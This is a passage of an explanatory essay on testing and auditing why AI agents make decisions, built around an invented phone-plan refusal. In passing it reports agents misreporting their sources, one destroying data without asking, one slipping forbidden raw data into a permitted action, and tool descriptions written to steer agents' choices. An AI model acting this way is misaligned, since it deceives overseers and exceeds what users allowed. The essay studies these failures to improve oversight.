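If the customer asks what else it considered, the agent may say that it thought about referring her to staff. The model can produce this answer from the list of tools alone. Showing that referral played a part in the decision takes other evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The agent names referral only after she asks | The model can find this option in the context |
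| A different model reads the run and names it too | The answer doesn't require any knowledge of the decision |
| The agent wrote about referral before it declined | The option was in the text and could have affected the reply |
| Before declining, it looked up something needed only for a referral | It took a step towards that option |
| Changing a fact about referral changes how often the agent refers | That fact affects the choice |

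The last kind of evidence suggests a workable definition. An agent weighed an option if information about that option affected whether the agent chose it. Suppose the company's instructions say that customers wait two days for a referral. If changing this to two minutes makes the agent refer the customer more often, the waiting time affected its decision. If no change to the information about referral affects the agent's choice, its claim to have considered referral means little.

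By this standard, a written plan is useful but not conclusive. When coding agents dropped a planned step, the plan showed that the option had existed before the decision, which no later answer can show. It didn't show that the agent had compared the step with what it did instead. Extracting plans with software also adds errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that 33 did not appear in the agent's text.

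The PocketOS agent said it should have asked first or found a solution that destroyed nothing. It never claimed that it had considered either alternative. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that the agent had rejected a safer option, which would be a more serious fault than never having considered one.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. "Did you consider referring me?" is a leading question, so an employee should first ask an open one. She can then ask about something impossible, such as a discount the agent has no tool to offer. If the agent says it considered the discount too, its "yes" about referral is weak evidence.

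An agent may also give a reason for rejecting an option, which is often easier to test than its claim to have considered the option. If the reason is that a company rule limits referrals, reruns without that rule can show whether it affected the decision. If the reason is that all the staff were busy, the log may be enough to refute it, because the agent received no information in her run about how busy they were.

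## Can tests from outside find the real factors and alternatives?

A company can test a decision without relying on the agent's own explanation by changing something in the context and measuring whether the decision changes. It can either calculate how likely the model was to produce the recorded action from each version of the context, or run the agent many times on each version and count how often it takes each action.

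### Scoring each part of a run

Attribution scores each part of the context by how much it contributed to an action. Most methods for agents rely on likelihoods. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities for each next token can calculate how likely it was to write a particular output.

Qian and colleagues divide a run into parts C₁, C₂ and so on, each a single observation or action. They reveal the parts to the model one at a time and calculate ψ, the log-likelihood of the action a that the agent eventually took. A part's score is the gain when it appears:

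ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gainᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Another common method, leave-one-out, starts with everything the agent had read, C, and removes one part:

lossᵢ = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without Cᵢ)

Suppose the phone company's model has a 0.12 probability of declining before it processes the payment history and 0.71 afterwards. (These figures are invented, like all those for the phone-plan case.) The gain is log(0.71/0.12), or about 1.8. Removing the payment history returns the probability to 0.12, so the loss is also 1.8. The gain and the loss are always equal for the last part of the context before the action, because both compare the same two contexts.

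For earlier parts, the gain and the loss can differ a lot. The rule about late payments is in the company's instructions, which come first in the context. Its gain may be small because there are no late payments yet for it to apply to. But removing the rule from the full context might lower the probability of declining from 0.71 to 0.15, a loss of about 1.6. Repeated information has the opposite effect. If the account record also mentions the late payments, the record produces a large gain when it appears, but removing it makes little difference because the payment history contains the same fact.

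### The refund and the eight test cases

Qian and colleagues introduce their method with the refund to a customer who had only asked about a late parcel. Nothing in that run failed, and the customer was probably pleased, so a search for errors would miss the influence of the remembered high scores. But the refund is only an illustration and not one of the eight runs they analysed.

In the closest of those eight, a family finance assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring part was an earlier message from the user, who had ignored the assistant's advice and bought an expensive laptop. In the highest-scoring sentence of that message, the user said the laptop had helped them earn $800.

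In another run, an agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual based on the report. In the outside test, the user's own request, which described the report's findings, scored highest. This contradicted the agent's claim about its sources.

To score single sentences, Qian and colleagues add two quantities. The drop is the fall in log-likelihood when they remove sentence s from the context C, and the hold compares the sentence alone with the full context:

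drop = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

hold = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

The term for the full context cancels in the sum, so the score is log p(a | s) − log p(a | C without s). It is high when the sentence alone supports the action better than the rest of the context does. This suits a clear instruction such as "send me the address", but it could undervalue a late payment, which means little without the policy.

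Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five marked. The top-scoring sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. With only eight runs, that gap amounts to one or two results. One older model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced all the runs and did the scoring.

### Why the two methods trade places

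A much larger test found weaker results. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,351 runs from existing tests of agents' safety and labelled the part of each run that mainly caused the agent's behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked that part first in the 1,349 runs the paper scored.

| Behaviour | Runs | Gain when a part appears | Loss when a part is removed |
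|---|---|---|---|
| Normal action | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Safety refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The gain method does best on normal actions and worst on refusals, while leave-one-out does the reverse. Chen and colleagues' results by distance help explain this. In 205 refusals, the labelled cause came immediately before the refusal. Both methods compare the same two contexts for that part, so they give it the same score, apart from a scaling that doesn't affect the ranking. Leave-one-out ranked it first in 94.6% of these runs, but the gain method did so in only 18.0%, so the gain method must often have given an earlier part a higher score. This is probably because the model starts with almost no context, so the first parts added make the recorded text much more likely, whatever their role in the decision.

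For normal actions, the labelled cause is usually the user's request near the start of the run. The request produces a large gain when it appears. By the time the agent acts, though, its own earlier steps also show what the task is, so removing the request has little effect. When at least one other step separated the cause from a normal action, leave-one-out found the cause in 12.0% of runs and the gain method in 46.9%. Both methods found the cause for all of the other 117 normal actions, where the only candidates were the system's instructions and the user's request.

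The refusals in this test are of harmful requests, so the table can't show which method would work better on a refused phone plan. The company could calculate both scores and investigate any disagreement between them. For example, a high loss with a low gain might point to a rule that matters only in combination with a later fact.

### What feature attribution misses

*From Features to Actions* examines older attribution methods, which score the features of a single input, such as the words in a job advertisement. Their results were stable when a simple model sorted advertisements into IT and other jobs. After small changes to the data, the new word ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one.

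The researchers then looked at 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. A language model marked each run for six kinds of problem, such as losing track of the state of a booking. The researchers trained a simple model to predict success from these marks and used feature attribution to explain its predictions. Failure to follow the user's intent ranked as the most influential problem, ahead of losing track of the state, which appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

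An engineer can use this to learn what tends to go wrong across many runs, but not what went wrong in a particular one. Similarly, late payments may be common among refused customers without being the reason the agent refused a particular customer. The paper recommends examining the sequence of steps in each run instead, but acknowledges that its own marks are mostly evidence of correlation and that the model assigning them may be wrong. The experiment applied attribution to a summary of each run, not to the agent's context, so it isn't evidence against the gain and leave-one-out methods.

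### Running the phone-plan decision again

Rerunning the agent doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. It also measures how often the agent takes each kind of action, whereas likelihood methods score the exact words of one reply. This difference matters for a refusal, which the agent could word in hundreds of ways.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their context, describes the basic design. The researcher keeps everything before step t fixed, edits only the context cₜ to get c̃ₜ, and draws N samples from the model M with each:

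original: a⁽ʳ⁾ ~ M(· | cₜ)

edited: ã⁽ʳ⁾ ~ M(· | c̃ₜ), for r = 1, …, N

Rerunning the whole task would cost more and be harder to interpret, because later steps might diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

The phone company restores the context from just before the agent declined and draws 100 replies. It then changes the dates of the March and April payments so that both arrived on time, and draws another 100. The results below are invented. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of underlying rates that fit each count reasonably well.

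| Action | As it was | Without the late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Declines | 71 (61–79%) | 9 (5–16%) |
| Refers her to staff | 22 (15–31%) | 11 (6–19%) |
| Changes the plan | 7 (3–14%) | 80 (71–87%) |

These counts differ a little from the earlier invented ones for the same decision (72, 24 and 4 for the original context), as two real batches would. The effect of the late payments on declining is 0.71 − 0.09 = 0.62. With n reruns of each version, the standard error of this difference is

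√[p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n] = √[(0.71 × 0.29 + 0.09 × 0.91)/100] ≈ 0.054

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 51 to 73 percentage points. Chance can't plausibly account for an effect this large, so the late payments are a key factor in the refusal. As in the earlier batch, they don't explain why the agent declined her rather than referring her.

The company can next identify the probable alternatives, again counting an action as probable if it happens in at least one rerun in ten. Referral qualifies, since even the bottom of its interval is 15%. Changing the plan may or may not qualify, because its interval includes 10%. Adding the earlier batch gives 11 plan changes in 200 reruns, with an interval of 3.1% to 9.6%, so the company can say that this alternative was available but not probable. An action that never appears in 100 reruns could still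 have a rate of almost 4%.

A company can use the same approach to check what an agent says about its reasons. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into separate claims. The system tests doubtful claims by editing the input and running the other model, then removes or rewrites any that fail. Predictions based on an explanation came true 46% of the time with these checks, and 18% of the time when the language model only reflected on its draft. The models being explained played a survival game and did not handle customers. But a claim like "I declined because of your late payments" is just as easy to test, and the table supports this one.

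### Tool names, descriptions and list order

The customer also asked why the agent opened her payment history. The answer could include factors that an agent is unlikely to mention, such as the order of its tools.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same function and description. GPT-4.1 correctly used the one listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, never correctly used the second. The researchers then alternated the order and added a sentence to one description, claiming that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. Both models used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

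Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten sets of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services. They repeated each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. Their measure of bias is

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i. It gives the proportion of choices that would have to move for every tool to get an equal share, so it runs from 0 to 0.8 for five tools. Preferences for particular tools scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on average. The researchers applied the same measure to positions in the list, and the scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Models relied more on position when no tool stood out.

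Scrambling the descriptions changed the choices more than scrambling the names did, but a statistical model based on seven features of the tools accounted for less than 40% of the variation. The models wrote brief reasoning before each choice, but a preliminary look suggested that this reasoning often didn't explain the choice.

These are older models, but newer work finds related effects. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. With praise, the nano model also chose a tool whose numerical limit was too small for the task in 51% of trials, up from 16%. Praise never moved choices towards a tool that covered the wrong area. Li and colleagues, whose tests of field names appear above, found that the list of details a tool accepts had the largest and most consistent effect after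 adjusting for position.

The tools in all these experiments did much the same job. Order matters far less when tools do different jobs. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested small models on a list of 15 distinct tools. Models with at least 4 billion parameters that were trained to follow instructions chose correctly almost every time, wherever the right tool appeared in the list.

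The phone company can test whether the order of its agent's list of tools helped lead the agent to the payment history. It can restore the context from just after the agent read the account, reorder the list and run the next step again. Suppose the agent opens the payment history in 81 of 100 reruns when that tool is listed first and in 58 of 100 when it is listed last, a difference of 23 percentage points with an interval of about 11 to 35. List order would then be part of the reason the agent opened the record, whatever purpose the agent gave.

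When several tools can do the same job, Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a small model first pick out the suitable ones and that software then choose among them at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the model picked were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones. The final choice is also easy to explain, because it is random by design. Random selection would be a poor way to choose between two customer records, however, since the company should prefer the one with less personal data.

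### Edits that no real customer would produce

One objection to all these tests is that an edited context may be unnatural. If the company deletes the payment history, the agent may react to the missing record rather than to the absence of late payments. Changing the two dates is better, because many real customers have a record with no late payments. But if the account still shows a late fee, the edited context contradicts itself.

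*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents that change the systems they work in. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order. If a tester corrects only the text the agent sees, the agent's history shows the order as active, but in the system it is still cancelled. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the tester must correct both or restart from before the cancellation.

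They also recommend a placebo, meaning a history of the same length with harmless content, to test whether editing itself changes the behaviour. The phone company could change the dates of two payments but keep both late. If the agent then declined much less often, the company could no longer attribute the earlier result to lateness alone.

Another of their proposed tests keeps the text identical and changes its apparent source. They cite an experiment that presented models with the same wrong claim as their own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the source. The phone company's edits should therefore keep each fact where the agent originally found it. "Two late payments" in a customer's message may not have the same effect as two late dates in the payment history.

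### Facts that work together

Testing the late payments one at a time would miss the cause if either is enough for a refusal, as with the six-month rule discussed earlier. The company would need to test all four combinations, again with invented figures:

| Late payments in the record | Declines in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| March and April | 71 |
| March only | 70 |
| April only | 70 |
| Neither | 9 |

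Correcting one payment lowers the count by only 1, while correcting both lowers it by 62. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, divides the credit in such cases with Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every possible order, as the Wells Fargo method for credit notices does. March raises the count from 9 to 70 if it comes first and from 70 to 71 if it comes second, so its value is

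½ × [(70 − 9) + (71 − 70)] = 31

April also gets 31, so the two together account for the full 62. But two payments that each independently added 31 refusals would get the same values. Correcting one of those would help the customer a lot, while correcting one here would hardly help. The company should keep the four counts, because she can't tell from the Shapley values alone what to correct.

Shah applies the method to the steps of a run. In an artificial model where a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, irrelevant step almost nothing. The sum was very close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah has so far checked the method only on artificial models with known answers.

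Shah also warns that rerunning a whole conversation from an early step can make that step seem to matter when it doesn't, because every later step is generated again too. Shah instead looks for the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance. In the phone-plan run, this is the reply itself, because 29 of 100 new replies didn't decline. The rule finds the last point at which the outcome was still open, but the cause may have entered the run earlier, as the late payments did, one step before the reply.

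### Closed models, imperfect replays and cost

Many companies rent a model whose provider doesn't reveal the likelihood of each token, which rules out the gain and leave-one-out methods in their usual form. Steering the model's activations requires even deeper access. Rerunning the model only requires being able to send the same context again.

Another option is to have an open model read the closed agent's run. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the open model's activations to look for unusual steps and find where a run went wrong. A small early mistake may lead to visible errors and repeated attempts, so later steps can look more suspicious than the mistake itself. The method therefore shifts some of the suspicion to the earlier steps they depend on. With Qwen3.5-9B as the open model, it found the labelled step in 23%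 to 62% of runs, depending on the test set. This may show an engineer where to look, but it can't establish what influenced the original agent, because the activations come from a different model.

A rerun also has to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued them with a fixed program instead of a model. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The task's final score never changed, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

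An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. The phone company can instead replay several hundred logged decisions unedited and check that refusals, referrals and plan changes occur about as often as they did originally. If they don't, the model or its settings may have changed, and the company can't rely on reruns to explain the old decisions. The tools in a replay should return recorded results so a test never changes a real customer's plan.

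The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the effect. With 20 reruns of each version instead of 100, the company might see 14 refusals with the late payments and 2 without. The difference would be 60 percentage points, give or take 24, which is enough to identify a key factor. Distinguishing an effect of 5 points from zero would take more than 600 reruns of each version. A company can reasonably ignore such small effects in one customer's case, but an auditor who suspects a slight bias against some neighbourhoods would need to measure them.

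Testing every sentence in a long policy would take many reruns and produce false alarms. At the usual 95% confidence level, about one or two of 30 irrelevant sentences would appear to matter by chance. If the company has access to likelihoods, it can use attribution to choose a few candidate sentences and then check them with fresh reruns.

### Are the labelled causes the real ones?

Most of the success rates above measure agreement with labels, which are themselves judgments. Qian and colleagues asked people which sentences had probably contributed, so their labels measure how plausible a cause seems. Chen and colleagues used language models to write and review their labels, and they acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

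Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. Their agents do back-office jobs for an online shop, such as paying refunds for late deliveries. After an agent fails, another model reads the run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. As a placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

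repair = (success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the original action)

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, a worthless diagnosis would seem to have fixed more than a quarter of failures.

Grok 4.7 had the highest repair score of the 13 models across 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models could be due to chance. In one refund case, the agent had failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email at the same step. All five continuations succeeded with seven of these rewrites, and four of five succeeded with the other two, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, which worked less well than the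 placebo at that step. All five continuations failed with the change, while three of five had succeeded with the placebo.

 The placebo at that earlier step had succeeded three times out of five, so this diagnosis made matters worse.

Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose, which is how a label would work. This score's correlation with actual repair was only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often but ranked eighth at repairing failures. They also cite a finding that a program that always blames the last step would match the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on existing tests.

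Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause. For example, forcing the phone company's agent to refer the customer would prevent the refusal whatever its cause. To find the cause, the company has to change the fact it suspects and let the agent decide.

Counting causes across many runs can mislead even when each cause is labelled correctly. In a set of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, the test's designers had put the harmful instruction in a service's response in 84.6% of the tasks. The instruction arrived that way in 84.9% of the successful attacks, which is almost the same share, so the figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. Similarly, if 85% of refused customers have a late payment, the company also needs to know what share of approved customers have one.

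## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

Reruns can show what caused a refusal, but most people affected by it see only a short text. The phone company's customer reads a reason in the chat, and the employee who handles her complaint reads a summary of the run. Experiments on such texts suggest that arguments for an answer tend to make people accept it whether or not it is right, while sources, visible contradictions and exact facts about what an agent did seem to help them find errors.

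### Judging a model's answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on wrong answers less than when they saw no explanation. Software that cleans up an agent's reasoning before a reviewer sees it could therefore remove contradictions that would help the reviewer catch a wrong decision.

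Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked 125 high-school graduates, 25 per condition, to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems were correct. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Most couldn't solve the problems themselves, much as a customer can't check an agent's decision.

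| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this, because reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for both sides, at a rate 7 points lower than with no explanation. But each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

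Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning texts. But a different model, given only the answer, had written the one-sided arguments. A phone company that chose its explanations by customer ratings might well choose the kind least connected to the decision.

In a smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required evaluating trust, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. However, people who simply follow a model that is usually right will also score higher, so an overall gain doesn't show that they would notice its mistakes.

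### Overseeing an agent's steps

Checking an agent means reviewing its sequence of actions as well as its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, which lets people watch and steer an agent as it browses the web.

In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants involved noticed.

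The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the process looked reasonable.

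For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked such a list to the full record of the run. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, but when participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The effect sizes (Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread) were 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence when wrong. With 12 participants, both estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval for the confidence effect runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

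An employee reviewing the phone-plan refusal could make the same mistake. "Read the account, read the payment history, found two late payments, declined" looks like a sensible process even if the agent overlooked a note that the bank had caused one of the delays.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people review an agent's finished work, though it didn't compare explanations. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each and warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore poor evidence that a company's human review works.

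The time people spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. An obvious failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The most encouraging results come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

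Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to approve or deny 12 requests. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| Display | Approved forbidden requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
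| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either display.

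The facts in these displays describe what the agent did and what its next action would do. In the working version, software assembles them from recorded tool calls, not from the agent's own description. The phone company's employee might likewise find the payment dates, the policy clause and the customer's notes more useful than the agent's argument for refusing. None of the studies described here tested this on customer accounts, and even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

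### Judging explanations by what readers can do

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. It proposes using these explanations to put technical findings into plain language, to give a human decision-maker arguments to weigh, and to present several points of view.

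Explanations work well when a person makes the decision. If the agent only advises an employee and cites a clause in the policy, the employee can read the clause and judge whether it applies. Whether the argument is good doesn't depend on what led the agent to write it.

Once the agent has decided, the customer needs the explanation for a different purpose. Suppose the agent attributes its refusal to her two late payments, so she pays on time for six months and asks again. If the real cause was a tool description that mentions only upgrades, the agent will refuse her again. The explanation harmed her because it was so easy to act on. She paid the higher price for six months, and nothing in the explanation gave her a reason to ask for a review.

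The paper accepts much of this objection. It states that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", and that self-explanations are not enough by themselves when an agent makes high-stakes decisions alone. But it argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models, because their outputs vary between runs and can change when someone removes a comma. If no test works, people can't tell which explanations are safe to act on.

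Repeated reruns with realistic edits solve much of that problem. Rerunning the agent with the change that an explanation recommends can also test actionability in the customer's case, by showing whether the decision changes. This tests faithfulness too. For someone who wants a different outcome from the same agent, the two standards largely coincide, so aiming for actionability doesn't remove the need for faithfulness. The paper proposes experiments on whether self-explanations improve people's decisions but doesn't report any.

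### Can the customer contest the refusal?

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which is knowing how to get a "yes" next time, from contestability, which concerns whether the current "no" was a mistake. They define contestability as having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They argue that counterfactual explanations, the standard tool for recourse, are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. The change described in a counterfactual may be unrelated to the wrong entry in a customer's record.

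Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a related limit. They describe a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, in two versions:

correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the set of true facts about the applicant, and p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts will repay. The lender has only its recorded facts x̃ and its model's estimate p̂. It chooses the cut-off τ. The applicant has grounds to overturn the decision if d̂(x̃) differs from d(x).

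Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved an applicant nearly identical to the one it rejected. If the two should receive the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The explanation therefore shows only that there is an error somewhere near the rejected applicant's case. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for two other common methods. LIME approximates the model around one case with a simple weighted sum, and Anchors looks for a few facts that nearly always lead to the same decision. When the output of either method conflicts with common sense, there is also an error nearby, but not necessarily in the decision being explained.

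They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

- **Wrong data:** the decision changes when someone corrects the record.
- **Neglected evidence:** a fact that the system never considered would overturn the decision, such as a letter in which the bank admits its error.
- **Conflicting predictions:** other models with equally good support disagree about this person.

The third is based on disagreement among equally good models. If a share q of them would approve an applicant and the rest would refuse her, and only one answer is right, then a model chosen at random is wrong about her with probability at least the smaller of q and 1 − q.

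The same arithmetic applies to reruns of an agent. In the latest invented batch, the phone company's agent declined in 71 of 100 runs and did something else in the other 29. If the policy makes declining either right or wrong in her case, the agent was wrong in at least 29% of runs. That is a good reason for a person to review her refusal, though it doesn't prove the refusal was an error. The argument fails if the policy allows both a refusal and a referral.

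The explanation the customer hears will rarely include such evidence. If it gives the payment dates, she can at least send the bank's letter, but she won't learn how often the agent decides otherwise.

Both papers recommend letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. She could ask what the agent would do if the April payment had been on time, and learn that it would still refuse because of the March payment. With an agent, each test would need many reruns, because a single run could mislead her.

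In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues more broadly, using credit scoring as the example, that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the law but tells people nothing they can use. In earlier research that the paper cites, people were unsure what to make of a text in which an AI had marked certain passages as important.

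Górski would instead require a justification that sets out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and the argument connecting them. We expect similar reasoning from a judge, rather than a description of brain activity or a statement that an expert decided. The phone-plan customer would be given the two payment dates, the clause on late payments and the reason it applies to her. She could dispute each of these, which she couldn't do with an attribution score.

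If the justification fails, the company should reverse the refusal, whatever caused it. Even with a sound justification, the customer still doesn't know whether the agent used those reasons or would have approved someone else with the same record. A justification is an argument for one side, and such arguments didn't help people reject wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Górski's case rests on legal analysis and experience of building such systems, not on a test of whether justifications help consumers. Justifications seem worth requiring alongside evidence of what caused the decision, but not in place of it.

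### When the company chooses the explanation

The phone company has a conflict of interest because it decides what the customer will learn about the refusal, and a successful challenge costs the company money and takes up staff time. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence they could use to challenge a decision.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) examines this situation, in which the party explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation want different things. It argues that the same decision can be explained in more than one way, so a company can deploy an accurate model and still produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without tuning the model against a particular explanation method. The company can influence the explanation by choosing the method,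 its settings, the exact shape of the model's boundary between "yes" and "no", and sometimes the reference data the method compares a case with, such as the reference profile in a US credit notice.

With an agent, the company can also choose the foil, which is the alternative the explanation compares with the decision. It can tell the customer why the agent declined her request instead of changing her plan, which directs her attention to her own late payments. It can leave out why the agent declined her request instead of referring her, which would point to a company rule she might challenge. Both explanations are faithful, so a company could always give the first without saying anything false.

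Customers are unlikely to recognize a misleading explanation by reading it. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants reported nearly as much trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. The study measured trust ratings, and people might be more careful when their own money is at stake.

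A company can limit its freedom to choose among explanations by fixing the explanation method and the comparisons before it knows who will complain, and by using them for every refusal. It can also let the customer choose which alternative the decision is compared with, so that a customer who asks "why didn't you refer me to someone?" gets an answer about referrals. An auditor would still need the saved context and permission to run other comparisons, because the explanations the company sent don't show which ones it left out.
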